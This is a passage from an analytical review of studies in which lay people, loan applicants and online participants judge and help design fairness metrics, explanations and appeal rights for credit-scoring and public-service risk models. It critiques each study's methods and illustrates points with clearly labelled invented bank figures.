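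All three teams therefore chose the same pair of metrics, plus consistency in one case. This may overstate their consensus, because adding a metric lets people agree without giving anything up. The order of the metrics also matters. Suppose the bank lowers its pass mark for foreigners from 60 to 57 points to close a gap with citizens in similar jobs, and refuses a citizen with 58. Under the first team's rule he can complain, and the counterfactual check will show that he is right, so the second test undoes what the first required. Under the third team's rule the bank keeps one pass mark for everyone, and the gap remains. Luo and colleagues report no team decision on a threshold or on which features count as legitimate, and a developer would need both decisions.

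Discussion did change the result, though. Luo and colleagues calculated the result of a simple points system, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Conditional statistical parity came first with 36 points, consistency second with 23 and counterfactual fairness third with 21. Yet every team adopted counterfactual fairness, and only one adopted consistency. In the first team, a member argued that explaining who someone's "neighbours" are is much harder than swapping male for female, a point she had not fully realised in her individual session.

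### When participants also choose the features

In EARN Fairness, the researchers decided in advance to check age, gender and foreign worker status. For *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues let people choose the features as well. They met each of 30 participants, 14 of whom had applied for a loan before, in person for nearly two hours. Participants first picked the features they wanted to protect and ranked them. They then chose a metric and a threshold for each feature, or described a metric of their own for the researcher to write down. Finally, they could change their ranking.

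The researchers analysed 26 of the 30 participants, who chose 6.15 features on average and, between them, every feature except the amount of credit. They chose gender and foreign worker status 21 times each, age 20 times, and whether the applicant has a registered telephone, a feature few lawyers would think of, 15 times. One participant said, "the whole telephone thing, I think that's just nonsense." Twelve people chose the number of dependants and ten chose the purpose of the loan, which one of them thought a bank should not judge.

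The participants' backgrounds may explain part of the ranking. The sessions took place in Glasgow, and 23 of the 26 participants were not British, so foreign worker status probably mattered personally to many of them. A group of British pensioners might well rank age first. Luo and colleagues tried to keep self-interest out by not telling participants whether they would get good or bad credit, but participants still knew their own nationality.

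The 26 participants produced 128 pairs of a feature and a fairness metric. Counterfactual fairness appears in 31 pairs, a custom metric in 28, equal opportunity in 20, and conditional statistical parity and consistency in 18 each. Twenty people used different metrics for different features, and the other six used the same one throughout. Most custom metrics combined ready-made ones. For example, two people wanted both equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness for the number of dependants.

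Again nobody chose demographic parity, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because participants may have seen objections to the metric before they formed a view of it. The new tool described each metric's strengths and limitations, and the researchers had written those descriptions using feedback from lay participants in earlier studies, including EARN Fairness.

Studies in other fields agree only in part. Luo and colleagues cite interviews about hiring in which people also wanted to add individual checks to group metrics. They also cite a study of software that predicts child maltreatment, in which participants mostly used one metric for every feature, though they had only three to choose from. In 2019 Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause showed people decisions about crime or skin cancer from two models at a time and asked which model discriminated more. Demographic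 parity matched the answers best. People may prefer demographic parity when they react to decisions and reject it when somebody explains the formula, but nobody has given both tasks to the same group.

Participants set strict thresholds, with an average tolerance of between 3.2% and 6% for the most popular pairs, although each average comes from only three to six people. Participants in the 2016 Bay Area workshops, by contrast, had mostly dismissed small percentage gaps as natural imperfection. The difference may come from the question Luo and colleagues asked, which was "the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept", since few people will volunteer to accept much unfairness. Their participants also did not have to give anything up in return, unlike the British jurors, who had to trade explanations against accuracy. Only one of the 18 participants in EARN Fairness mentioned that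 a stricter threshold might make the model less accurate.

### The four people left out

Luo and colleagues excluded four participants for judging fairness by whether an applicant can afford the loan. These four chose features such as the amount of credit, existing loans and the state of the applicant's current account, and deliberately ignored gender. The researchers also dropped some answers from three others, who did not want the model to use gender, foreign worker status, the telephone or the length of time at an address.

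Luo and colleagues had a coherent reason for the exclusions. The study was about outcomes, specifically whom to protect, by which metric and up to what threshold. A participant who says the model should consider only ability to repay is describing how to build it, and a threshold for acceptable unfairness makes little sense for that answer. They also report the exclusions openly and describe the four participants' views.

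Still, excluding the four participants changes the findings. The amount of credit is the only feature that none of the other 26 chose, but the excluded participants did choose it. Gender concerned 21 of the 26 (81%), but the share falls to 21 of 30 (70%) if the four, who ignored gender, are counted. Three of the four had applied for a loan, compared with 11 of the other 26, so the exclusion removed people with more experience of lending than average. The four also shared the view of the Italian loan officers, who wanted to accept anyone who could afford the loan.

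Outcomes and model-building are also harder to separate than the exclusion implies. Counterfactual fairness, the most popular metric in the study, checks whether changing a feature changes the decision, so a model that never sees the feature passes automatically. The analysis therefore kept a participant who chose counterfactual fairness for the telephone feature but excluded one who wanted that feature removed from the model, though both wanted it to make no difference.

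For a bank collecting requirements, the excluded answers are at least as useful as the others, because they show what people wanted but could not express with the tool.

### Forty-seven criteria in participants' own terms

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo and colleagues asked 18 participants for their own ideas of fairness before introducing the metrics. Thirteen participants tried to put themselves in other people's position, and five reasoned from their own, including one who had once been refused for being an immigrant.

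Participants then saw cards explaining the eight metrics and turned their ideas into criteria. They could also redefine the groups. One participant protected people under 25 and over 65, whereas experts using this dataset normally protect only the under-25s. By the end, participants had 47 criteria.

| Kind of criterion | Criteria | People | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One existing metric | 15 | 8 | Equal opportunity for unskilled workers and everyone else |
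| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 | Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity for gender, both at once |
| New outcome metric | 6 | 5 | Equal treatment of foreign and other workers with bad credit and short loans |
| Rule about procedure | 18 | 12 | Leave out gender, foreign worker status and the telephone |

Only two of the 15 criteria in the first row concern a legally protected feature. The example for new outcome metrics deserves a closer look, because it shows what participants added. Written as a formula, it requires that

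Among people with loans of 0–24 months for whom Y = 0, foreign workers and other workers have the same probability of receiving the prediction Ŷ = 1.

This is predictive equality, applied only to short loans. At the invented bank, 30 citizens and 25 foreigners would not repay. Suppose their loans divide as follows.

| Applicants who would not repay | Citizens approved | Foreigners approved | Gap in points |
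|---|---|---|---|
| Loans up to 24 months | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 30 |
| Longer loans | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | −2 |
| All loans | 4 of 30 (13%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 9 |

Ordinary predictive equality shows a gap of 9 points, which someone with a 10-point threshold would accept. The participant's version shows that the bank gives the benefit of the doubt to citizens with short loans but never to foreigners. The bank could then approve some of the foreigners, who would end up in debt, or refuse the three citizens, which would help only the bank.

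The example also shows that such criteria are fragile. If the bank had approved one more foreigner with a short loan, the gap would be 20 points instead of 30. The problem is worse in the real dataset, which records 963 of the 1,000 applicants as foreign workers. A test set of 200 contains about seven applicants who are not, and most of those have good credit. When a participant's group was empty, the researchers filled it with synthetic applicants from a statistical model of the data. Results for the rarest groups, which are often the ones people worry about, could therefore describe synthetic applicants rather than real ones.

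Luo and colleagues describe this criterion as covering loans of up to one year, but their formula covers 24 months. The difference is harmless in a study, but at a bank it would change whom the criterion protects. The participant had confirmed the criterion, but a lay participant is unlikely to catch an error in a formula.

### How new the new metrics are

Three of the six new outcome metrics, each from a different participant, use the false negative rate, which is the share of people with good credit whom the model wrongly rates as bad. It is calculated as FN / (TP + FN), where FN is the number of people with good credit rated as bad and TP is the number rated as good. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that experts often use this rate, but they call it new because participants worked it out themselves without having been shown it.

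Equal opportunity compares the share of good payers whom the model approves, TP / (TP + FN), across groups. The false negative rate is one minus that share, so any gap between groups is the same size whichever measure a bank uses. For example, if a hypothetical bank's model approves 80% of the good payers in each group, the false negative rate is 20% in each group.

The difference lies in how participants used it. Luo and colleagues describe these three criteria as measures of the model's overall performance, without a comparison between groups. The invented bank refuses 19 of its 95 good payers, which is 20%. If all 19 were foreigners, the overall rate would still be 20%, but the bank would be turning away 19 of the 25 foreigners who would repay and none of the citizens. A limit on the overall false negative rate protects applicants in general against wrongful refusal, but it does not ensure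 that refusals fall evenly between groups.

Three people with no AI training independently decided that fairness means not refusing someone who would repay, whatever group they belong to. A refused applicant could use the rate of such refusals to see how often the bank is wrong about people like her. The participants specified which people to compare and under what conditions, but the result isn't evidence that lay participants invent mathematics that experts have missed.

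### Rules about what the model may use

Eighteen of the 47 criteria are about procedure, more than in any other category, and 12 of the 18 participants wrote at least one of these. This suggests that the views left out of the previous study were not marginal. Ten of the procedural criteria only ban certain features. The other eight are more elaborate; for example, one participant wanted the model to use credit history and savings, give gender and age a weight of zero, and give credit history the most weight.

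A developer can check these rules in minutes, which is a great advantage over "treat people fairly". But the size of a weight depends on the feature's unit. A model that records savings in thousands of euros will have a larger weight for savings than one that records them in single euros, so the developer has to put the features on a common scale before checking which counts most. A ban on gender also doesn't stop a model from picking up gender through working hours or job type. To find out whether it does, the bank needs to know applicants' gender. One participant partly conceded this when she accepted that a bank might collect it for statistics.

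The tool scored procedural rules by the share that the model follows. If a participant wrote six rules and the model broke only the one banning the use of gender, the model would score 83% and would be rated fair under a tolerance of 20%. A participant who cares about gender more than the other five rules combined could write the ban as a separate criterion and give it priority, since the tool let people rank whole criteria and 13 participants set such priorities.

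### Whether participants understood the metrics

These choices are useful only if people understand them. The January participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on ten multiple-choice questions and found the work mentally demanding but not overwhelming. In the other two studies, the researchers judged understanding from what participants said while thinking aloud. Eight of the 18 participants in EARN Fairness found the tool mentally taxing, and one said, "I can understand how they are calculated but don't know what the point is."

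Participants scored much lower in a test that gave them less help. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 35 human resources staff and 35 job seekers work online and alone with FairAware, a dashboard for checking a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The dashboard shows four metrics and combines them into one overall score, using weights that the user can change. The research team included Simone Stumpf, who also worked on all three credit studies.

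Participants' median score on a test of understanding was 39.6% after a nine-minute tutorial and 43.2% after about 15 minutes with the dashboard. Even so, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a feature of their choice. Only the time they spent, not their understanding, predicted whether they succeeded. The dashboard displays the worst score prominently, so people can find it without knowing what it measures.

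The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because most of FairAware's questions were open, while multiple choice lets people guess. But personal teaching probably explains some of the difference too, and a bank with a million customers could not teach each of them in person for an hour and a half.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Those already familiar with graphs or fairness metrics felt they understood the dashboard but scored little better than the rest. Verheyden and colleagues warn that such people could mislead a team, and suggest a short comprehension check before a group weighs its members' opinions.

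This is sensible as a teaching aid but troubling as a condition for having a say, because it would give less weight to people with little schooling, who may have the most to lose from a scoring model. Specialists also make mistakes. Verheyden and colleagues give an example of somebody who misunderstands a high impact ratio as a sign that the system is fair, when it "actually indicates the opposite". But that person is right by the researchers' own definition, since they divide a group's rate by that of the most favoured group and flag values *below* 0.8.

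### Requirements for a fairness tool

The sessions give developers more precise instructions than the open discussions did, some based on what participants did and others on where they got stuck.

| What happened in the sessions | What a tool should therefore do |
|---|---|
| People protected features such as the telephone, and drew their own age groups | Accept any feature, with group boundaries that the user sets |
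| Most people changed metric from one feature to the next | Store a separate metric and threshold for each feature |
| People combined metrics, and teams put them in order | Offer "both" and "this one first", and warn when the model cannot satisfy both |
| Two thirds of the January participants wrote procedural rules | Let users ban a feature or limit its weight, then show how the decisions change |
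| Some groups contained almost nobody | Show how many people are behind each percentage, and withhold results for tiny groups |
| People could calculate a metric but not see its point | State results in people, such as how many more applicants would get a loan |
| A perfect score is 0% on group metrics and 100% on individual ones | Put every metric on one scale, where lower always means fairer |
| Ten of 26 people changed their ranking after learning about the metrics | Allow changes at any stage |
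| One team reached deadlock, and two people dominated another | Show everyone's choices and reasons, and fix a rule for deadlock beforehand |

FairAware already hides results for very small groups, and Luo and colleagues themselves propose the single scale. No tool in these studies meets every requirement on the list; the January tool, for instance, could not handle feature bans.

Even a perfect tool would leave the bank with conflicting answers. The bank could adopt the most popular pair of feature and metric, but that choice can reflect a common prejudice. It could ask customers to negotiate, which worked with teams of five and six but becomes unwieldy with thousands. Or it could use software to search for a model that comes as close as possible to meeting everyone's criteria at once. Luo and colleagues consider this approach immature, and in EARN Fairness they remarked that it answers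 a social problem with more technology.

### One dataset, and nothing at stake

The three credit studies all use the German Credit dataset, so they share its faults. The statistician Ulrike Grömping reported in 2019 that the dataset's published key contains errors, and that nobody can recover applicants' sex from the data because one code covers both single men and women who are not single. The Glasgow researchers took gender from the feature that contains this code. This does not affect participants' reasons for caring about gender, but any gap they saw on screen between men and women may have been a gap between other groups.

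The model was also unusually easy to inspect because it was a logistic regression, so a researcher could check at a glance whether a feature's weight was zero. The January researchers acknowledge that tools for more complex models would need other ways to estimate how much a feature matters.

The researchers recruited mainly through university channels and social media. In EARN Fairness, 17 of the 18 participants had a degree, as did 29 of the 30 in *I think this is fair* and 14 of the 18 in January. Most were in their twenties or thirties. A researcher sat with each participant, explained the system and answered questions, and in January also helped phrase the criteria. The researchers took care not to offer opinions on fairness, but they chose which eight metrics to present and how to describe them. Most of the outcome criteria participants wrote use or adapt those eight.

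Nobody in these sessions stood to gain or lose a loan. People could ask for near-perfect fairness on six features at once without meeting the customers who would be charged higher interest or refused loans as a result. They also knew that no bank would act on their answers. An applicant who has been refused a loan might care only about the feature she blames for the refusal, and she might accept a looser threshold if it got her the loan.

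## Larger tests of what the workshops asked for

Twelve loan applicants had told researchers what they would want to see before calling a scoring model fair. Testing whether seeing those things helps people judge a model better takes more people and a model with a fault the researchers already know about. Nakao and colleagues put their finished interface online with a model they knew refused foreigners too often, and let several hundred strangers look for problems.

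### 388 people and a model that refused foreigners

The researchers trained the model on 700 past loan decisions from a financial company and showed participants its decisions on another 300 applications. Disparate impact by nationality was 0.854 in the company's own decisions, which passes the usual threshold of 0.8, but 0.718 in the model's. Nobody added this bias deliberately; it appeared during training. The model was also a weak predictor. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected applications, was 0.618, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

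Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and received £3.50 for about half an hour. After a five-minute tutorial, they used the interface however they liked for 20 minutes. The researchers asked them only to consider whether the system's decisions were fair and to suggest improvements. The researchers didn't use attention checks because they didn't want to disturb people while they worked. They removed 155 participants afterwards for finishing implausibly fast, not using the interface or leaving questionnaires incomplete.

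The results cover only the 388 of 543 people who engaged with the tool. If a bank put it online, many customers might click past it. About three quarters of the 388 had some programming experience, some familiarity with AI or statistics, or both, so the group was probably better prepared than the average loan applicant.

In over 75% of responses, people said there was nothing else they wanted to see or do with the tool, although participants rated the mental effort as relatively high. But few people compared individual applications, which workshop participants had repeatedly asked to do. While 250 people used the panel for comparing similar applications, only 67 (17%) went on to compare individual ones. Workshop participants had seen just four forms, two of them nearly identical, whereas online users had to find a useful pair among 300. The low use supports the suspicion that the workshop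 materials created some of the demand for comparisons, though the panel may also have been hard to use.

On average, each participant marked 28 applications as fair and 7 as unfair. Of the marks on foreigners' applications, 24% were "unfair", compared with 16% for citizens' applications. Nakao and colleagues conclude that participants seemed able to identify the problem with nationality. The breakdown of all 2,637 "unfair" marks makes this conclusion less certain.

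| Share of all "unfair" marks | Accepted applications | Rejected applications |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 57.6% | 20.1% |
| Foreigners | 7.9% | 14.4% |

Participants placed nearly two thirds of their marks on applications the model had accepted, so they mostly objected to loans they thought it should have refused. For foreign applicants the pattern reversed, with nearly two thirds of the marks on rejections. Participants may have noticed that the model was refusing foreigners who deserved a loan, or they may have judged each refusal on its merits without thinking about nationality, and foreigners had more refusals to object to. Many participants said afterwards that they had found no systematic errors.

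Objecting to loans for citizens can also narrow the gap without helping any foreigners. The invented bank from earlier approves 60 of 100 citizens and 21 of 50 foreigners, so the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. If it refused eight more citizens without changing any decisions for foreigners, the ratio would rise to 0.42 / 0.52 = 0.81.

### Half the participants made the model worse

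Of the 388 participants, 230 also suggested new feature weights, for about four applications each. Nakao and colleagues calculated the effect of these changes after the sessions. Applied together, the suggestions raised disparate impact from 0.718 to 0.814, just over the threshold. Applied one person at a time, the suggestions of 115 people raised it, to 0.91 on average, and those of the other 115 lowered it, to 0.63 on average.

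The researchers calculated the combined and individual results in different ways, so the difference between them may not come from individual errors cancelling out. For the combined result, they averaged the weights people had suggested for each application and used those averages for that application alone, keeping the original weights where nobody had suggested a change. In effect, each altered application had its own scoring model. For the individual results, they built one model per person from the average of that person's suggestions. A bank could not use the combined method for new customers, because a new application arrives without any suggested weights.

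The second method is closer to what a bank could do. With it, the average ratio over all 230 people is about 0.77, which is better than the original model's but still below 0.8. The people who improved the ratio moved it further than the others did, but a bank that picked one volunteer at random would have an even chance of getting a less equal model.

The improvement may not have been deliberate. The weights people suggested for nationality did not differ significantly between those who raised the ratio and those who lowered it. The clearest difference was in the credit risk level, which counted against applicants. Those who raised the ratio gave it a weight of −0.81 on average, compared with −1.0 for the others. Perhaps foreigners in the data tended to have worse risk ratings, so giving the rating less weight helped them. If so, people could make the model fairer by nationality without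 noticing nationality, and changing the nationality weight directly could achieve little.

"Worse" here means worse by disparate impact, a measure participants never saw on screen and may not have cared about. When they described how they judged fairness, 26% mentioned whether the applicant could afford the loan, 16% equality of opportunity and 15% individual fairness. Someone who judges fairness by affordability might increase the weight of income. If foreigners earn less, disparate impact would fall, and that person would count as one of the 115 who made things worse. Nakao and colleagues acknowledge that the metric may be the wrong one and that future work should try others, including users' own criteria.

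The ratio also doesn't measure whether the new decisions were good. A bank that approved every applicant would have a disparate impact of 1, but many of its customers would default. The researchers report the model's accuracy before the changes but not after them, so any loss of accuracy from raising the ratio from 0.718 to 0.814 is unknown. The loss may have been small because the model started so close to guessing, but a lender would want to know its size before giving people the controls.

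The largest gap is that all 388 people used the same interface, so the study cannot show that the panels from the workshops were responsible for the results. A plain list of applications with a "fair" and an "unfair" button might have produced the same marks. The study does show that a few hundred people could use what 12 people had helped to specify, and that their suggestions contained some useful information.

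In follow-up studies, Taka and colleagues tackled several of these problems, such as users' changes having no visible effect. They used public loan data because nobody outside the project could replicate the earlier study, which used private data. They trained a more complex model on 70,000 past loans, collected feedback from 58 lay people, and measured how that feedback affected accuracy and seven fairness metrics.

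### What the cultural comparison can bear

Nakao and colleagues also looked for cultural differences, using Geert Hofstede's framework, which scores countries on six dimensions, such as how uncomfortable people are with uncertainty. They assigned each of the 388 participants their country's scores, then split them into high and low groups on each dimension.

People from countries that score high on avoiding uncertainty marked an average of 7.4 applications as unfair, compared with 4.5 for people from low-scoring countries. People from countries that score low on "indulgence", the acceptance of enjoying life freely, marked an average of 7.4, compared with 5.5 for people from high-scoring countries. The suggested weights raised disparate impact in all 12 groups, to between 0.79 and 0.89. The researchers infer that culture can explain differences in how people judge and improve fairness.

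This analysis relies too much on country averages. Hofstede warns against using the survey to score individuals, but this method gives every Portuguese participant the same score for unease about uncertainty. The researchers do compare groups, as Hofstede recommends, but they sort the same 388 people into groups six times, and the more comparisons they make, the more will look significant by chance. They suggest that Portuguese people might judge applications as less fair than Swedes would, but say they don't have enough data to confirm it.

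The sample is also a poor match for the workshops. A third of the workshop participants were in Japan, but of the 388 people online, 345 came from Europe and two from Asia. The study therefore cannot test Yuri Nakao's remark that fairness meant something different to the Japanese participants. Read cautiously, the results suggest that people in different countries may use the same tool differently. A bank operating in several countries should check this itself, without using Hofstede's scores.

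### More information makes a refusal seem fairer

Other researchers have run experiments comparing versions of separate elements that workshop participants had asked for. *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making* (Schöffer, 2023), a thesis from Karlsruhe, describes an experiment with 397 people recruited on Prolific. They read about someone whose home loan application had failed, and Schöffer varied how much the company explained.

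The first group learned only that the company had refused the loan. The second also learned that an automated system had made the decision, which features it had used and the applicant's value for each. The third also saw the features ranked by importance, and the fourth saw all of this plus three counterfactuals. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, the system's trustworthiness and informational fairness, meaning whether they had received an adequate explanation of the decision.

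| What participants saw | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness | Share who did not ask for more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 | 21% |
| Also the features and values | 2.93 | 3.10 | 54% |
| Also a ranking of the features | 3.30 | 3.43 | 63% |
| Also three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 | 78% |

Showing people only the list of features did not significantly raise either rating, although fewer of them said something was missing. It mostly led them to ask new questions, such as why the company considered these features and not others, how much each one counted, and whether being married helped or hurt. A bank that responds to the demand for full disclosure by printing a list of features would probably get the same questions.

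The counterfactuals raised informational fairness further but did not significantly increase trust. One fictional applicant earned $3,069 a month and wanted to borrow $71,000 over 480 months. The applicant would have got the loan with a co-applicant earning at least $800 a month, with a term of 408 months or less, or for a property in a rural area. Twenty researchers had chosen which features an applicant could realistically change, including property area. Several participants pointed out that moving to the country does not make anyone better able to repay a debt. Another found it odd that the loan term ranked so low in importance when changing it could reverse the decision. The importance ranking and the counterfactual were both correct, but they were calculated separately and appeared to contradict each other.

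Informational fairness ratings should rise when people get more information, because they include agreement with statements such as having received enough information to judge the procedure. The rise in trust is more worrying, because the quality of the system stayed the same. Schöffer warns that a company could exploit this effect to make people trust a bad system, and proposes a test with one good system and one bad one. If explanations help people judge, more explanation should raise informational fairness for both systems but lower trust in the bad one. Until someone runs that test on loan refusals, higher trust could mean that people are better informed or just more easily reassured.

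A second experiment in the same thesis gave all participants the same explanation of a refused loan, but told half that a person had made the decision and half that a system had. Participants rated the automated decision as fairer, contrary to Schöffer's expectation, mainly because they thought a machine would be objective. The preference was stronger among those who knew more about AI, though nothing in the explanation justified it. In the online loan study, the model had treated foreigners worse than the lender's past decisions had.

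### The right to appeal counted for more than the explanation

The holiday landlords had wanted reasons, a human reviewer and a way to object. Mireia Yurrita Semperena, who led those interviews, tested all three using a loan refusal in her Delft thesis, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (2025). She first showed 58 people five kinds of explanation. Twenty-five preferred a combination of feature weights and counterfactuals, nine weights alone, nine counterfactuals alone, eight a similar past case and seven a ranking of features.

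The low score for similar cases is surprising, because the loan applicants had wanted comparisons so much. The reason may be that the applicants wanted to see people like themselves who had got a different result, while these 58 people saw whichever past application was most similar. Participants who disliked case-based explanations found them less fair, and a person who has just been refused may well see little use in being shown someone else who was refused.

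In the main experiment, 267 people each read one of 24 versions of a story about Kim, whose loan application had been rejected. The versions differed in whether Kim wanted the money for a house or a holiday, whether Kim received the preferred explanation, and whether the system was fully automated or had an employee check cases in which it had low confidence. In some versions Kim had no right to appeal, in others Kim could object and add information, and in the rest Kim could ask a different person to decide again.

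Explanations raised informational fairness, and the right to appeal raised procedural fairness. Whether the loan was for a house or a holiday made no detectable difference to either effect. A one-point rise in procedural fairness went with a 0.87-point rise in how fair the decision seemed overall, compared with 0.27 points for informational fairness. If this holds for real refusals, a bank that can make only one improvement should add a right to appeal rather than redesign its explanations.

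Even with an appeal, though, participants did not think Kim had much chance to express a view. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated that chance at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the right to object and −0.65 with a new reviewer. They also doubted that Kim could influence the result. The appeals were only descriptions, so nobody saw one succeed.

Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and the data favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by about seven to one. Even so, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, as people had in almost every workshop, whether or not their version already included some. The employee in the story did quality control on uncertain cases, which is very different from listening to Kim or making an exception. Some participants also valued speed and thought that a machine would treat everyone alike. In exploratory analyses,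 the employee may have made the process seem slightly less consistent and more open to bias.

Yurrita Semperena later studied human involvement separately and found that it makes decisions seem fairer. The effect depended on who made the final decision, but also on who the decision-makers were, what type of model they used and where the data came from. "Involve a human" is therefore too vague a requirement, because a developer could meet it without changing anything for the applicant.

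### What people could do with an explanation

All of these ratings depend on what people say about their own understanding. In the Vienna interviews about the Austrian employment algorithm, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (*On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 2023) gave participants tasks instead. Thirty people followed a fictional job-seeker named Hannah through a flowchart of the system, ten with written comments, ten in conversation with the researcher and ten by clicking buttons on a web page.

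Participants then estimated the chances of other job-seekers and judged whether the system's score and the employee's decision were fair. They also explained in their own words how the algorithm would handle a new case, and why it gave different scores to a woman who cared for relatives and an otherwise similar man who did not. Someone who had only memorised the flowchart would find these explanations hard to give.

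The text group struggled most, although six of its ten members had university degrees. Nobody could look back at the explanation during the tasks, and people with less schooling forgot more of it in all formats. These difficulties also affected how people judged fairness. A 24-year-old car mechanic who had read the text thought one classification was fair "because I was of the same opinion". A 26-year-old mechanic who had talked the explanation through argued that the score in another case was too low and that the employee might lack experience in placing people. Of the 20 people who received the explanation through conversation or the web page, only one would have preferred text.

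The advantage of conversation is uncertain. Schmude and colleagues measured understanding by what people said, and people in the conversation group said more, so they had more chances to show understanding. That group also responded with more empathy and self-reflection, but it included three job-seekers, who tended to respond with empathy in general, while the text group had none. With ten people per format, the researchers could not separate these effects. People can also reread a refusal letter, which participants could not do with the text in the study.

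Everyone in the study could say whether they thought the system was fair. Participants who understood more gave reasons the employment service could act on, such as a shortage of catering workers that the algorithm did not take into account.

### Explanations that people like and explanations that help

The newest experiments add to the evidence that people like explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts that explain an AI system's output, with or without an added explanation by a large language model. With the added explanation, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people who could try out counterfactuals reported more trust and understanding than people with fixed explanations, though sometimes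 at the expense of more mental effort. Participants in that study also often treated "understandable" and "fair" as the same thing.

That confusion is a serious problem for anyone who uses ratings to evaluate a fairness tool. A clear explanation of a discriminatory rule ("we subtract ten points from foreigners") ought to make people angrier than an unclear one. If clarity alone makes decisions feel fair, a bank can improve its ratings by writing clearer explanations while still refusing the same people.

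Experiments that measured decisions have had less favorable results. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier ones. In the first, people accepted an AI system's advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate. In the second, explanations that went beyond stating the system's confidence did not significantly change people's trust, and could make their decisions less accurate. A 2020 paper by Zana Buçinca and others, which Nakao and colleagues cite, similarly found that people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed with an explanation.

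Daish and colleagues wanted to know whether an explanation could make people's own decisions fairer. They asked 48 people without expert knowledge to grant or deny parole to prisoners, using records from Broward County in the United States. Since the original records are racially skewed, the researchers copied each criminal history across racial and gender groups. For example, a white woman charged with battery and without earlier convictions was matched with a white man, a Black woman and a Black man with the same history. Any difference in how readily participants released them therefore had to come from the participants.

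Each person decided some cases alone, some with a recommendation from an AI system, and some with a recommendation plus a picture of how biased the system might be against an ethnic group. With the picture, their decisions showed significantly less bias by sex and by ethnicity than when they decided alone, and their performance on the task improved.

This is better evidence than a rating because it concerns what people did. The success is fairly artificial, though, because the researchers had balanced the AI's recommendations to favour no group and used a random number generator to produce the bias shown in the pictures. Participants were therefore responding to a warning about bias rather than to a real fault in a model. The picture improved fairness only marginally compared with the balanced recommendations alone, so those recommendations may account for much of the gain over unaided decisions.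 In a bank whose AI gave skewed recommendations, the warning would have to counteract that bias, and this experiment doesn't show whether it could.

In a third experiment in the Karlsruhe thesis, Schöffer asked people to work with a system that classified short biographies by occupation, such as professor or teacher, and let them override it. People relied on the system differently depending on whether the explanation showed that it used sensitive information such as gender. One pattern of reliance made the final decisions fairer and the other made them less fair. This suggests that adding an explanation to a loan officer's system could make the officer's decisions fairer or less fair, depending on what the explanation shows.

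The parole experiment casts some doubt on the idea that designers should give people what they ask for. Information about bias between groups helped in that experiment, but the loan applicants in the workshops did not ask for fairness metrics. They did ask for a panel for comparing applications, but only one in six online users used it to compare individual cases. People's requests are still good evidence of what they find missing or insulting in a refusal, but they are weaker evidence of what will help someone notice an unfair decision. Researchers have to test that by showing people unfair decisions and seeing whether they notice the unfairness.

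### Co-designed against expert-designed

None of these studies compares an explanation that affected people helped to design with one that experts designed for them. The online loan study had a co-designed interface but no alternative to compare it with. The Delft experiment used the explanation that 58 lay people had liked best, but compared it with giving no explanation, which almost any explanation would beat. In the first Karlsruhe experiment, researchers chose all the explanations, and participants quickly found fault with the advice about rural property. My guess is that loan applicants in a workshop might have removed that advice before it reached anybody.

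A direct test would not be especially difficult. Researchers could take one scoring model with a known bias, such as the one with a disparate impact of 0.718, and one set of refusals, a few of which rest on wrong data. Half the participants would see the screens from the workshops, and the other half would see a refusal letter written by a bank's compliance team and containing the same facts. The researchers would count how many wrong refusals each group caught, how many correct ones they disputed by mistake, and how many people could say what to do next. They should also ask which version people liked, but record those answers separately.

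## Workshops about systems used by public services and charities

Researchers have held workshops and similar sessions about several real systems, such as software that a county uses to rank homeless people for housing. The county can respond to participants' criticism, unlike the invented bank that most applicants in the loan studies were judging. Many participants in these sessions already had strong views about the organisation before anyone mentioned its software.

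### Two rounds of workshops on child protection

Child protection agencies in many parts of the United States use predictive risk models when they decide which reported families to investigate. These models use government records, such as earlier reports about the family, to estimate how likely a later event is. Abuse itself rarely shows up in records, so developers predict a stand-in for it, such as whether the agency will take the child into care. A worker sees the score and decides whether to investigate.

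*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reports on workshops with 83 people, including families that had dealt with child welfare services, agency employees and service providers. The researchers were helping an agency develop a risk model. They asked participants about scenarios tied to particular design choices, according to *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022).

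Participants were uncomfortable with algorithmic decisions, largely because they distrusted the existing system. Toi Āria, a New Zealand design research group that helped run the workshops, summarises the remedies as greater transparency and better communication. Two of the five researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, had helped to develop the risk model used by Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, so they knew the subject well but also had reason to look for ways to make such models acceptable. Transparency helps people who distrust a system because they can't see how it works. It is less useful to a mother who distrusts the agency because it once took her child, since she learns from a clear explanation only how the agency will judge her next time.

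Stapleton, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues worked independently of any agency and asked whether anyone should use risk models at all. They ran seven Zoom workshops with 35 people, in groups of four to seven. Fourteen participants were parents an agency had investigated, and 20 had worked for an agency or trained in child social work; some belonged to both groups. Two workshops were for parents only, to avoid conflicts and power imbalances.

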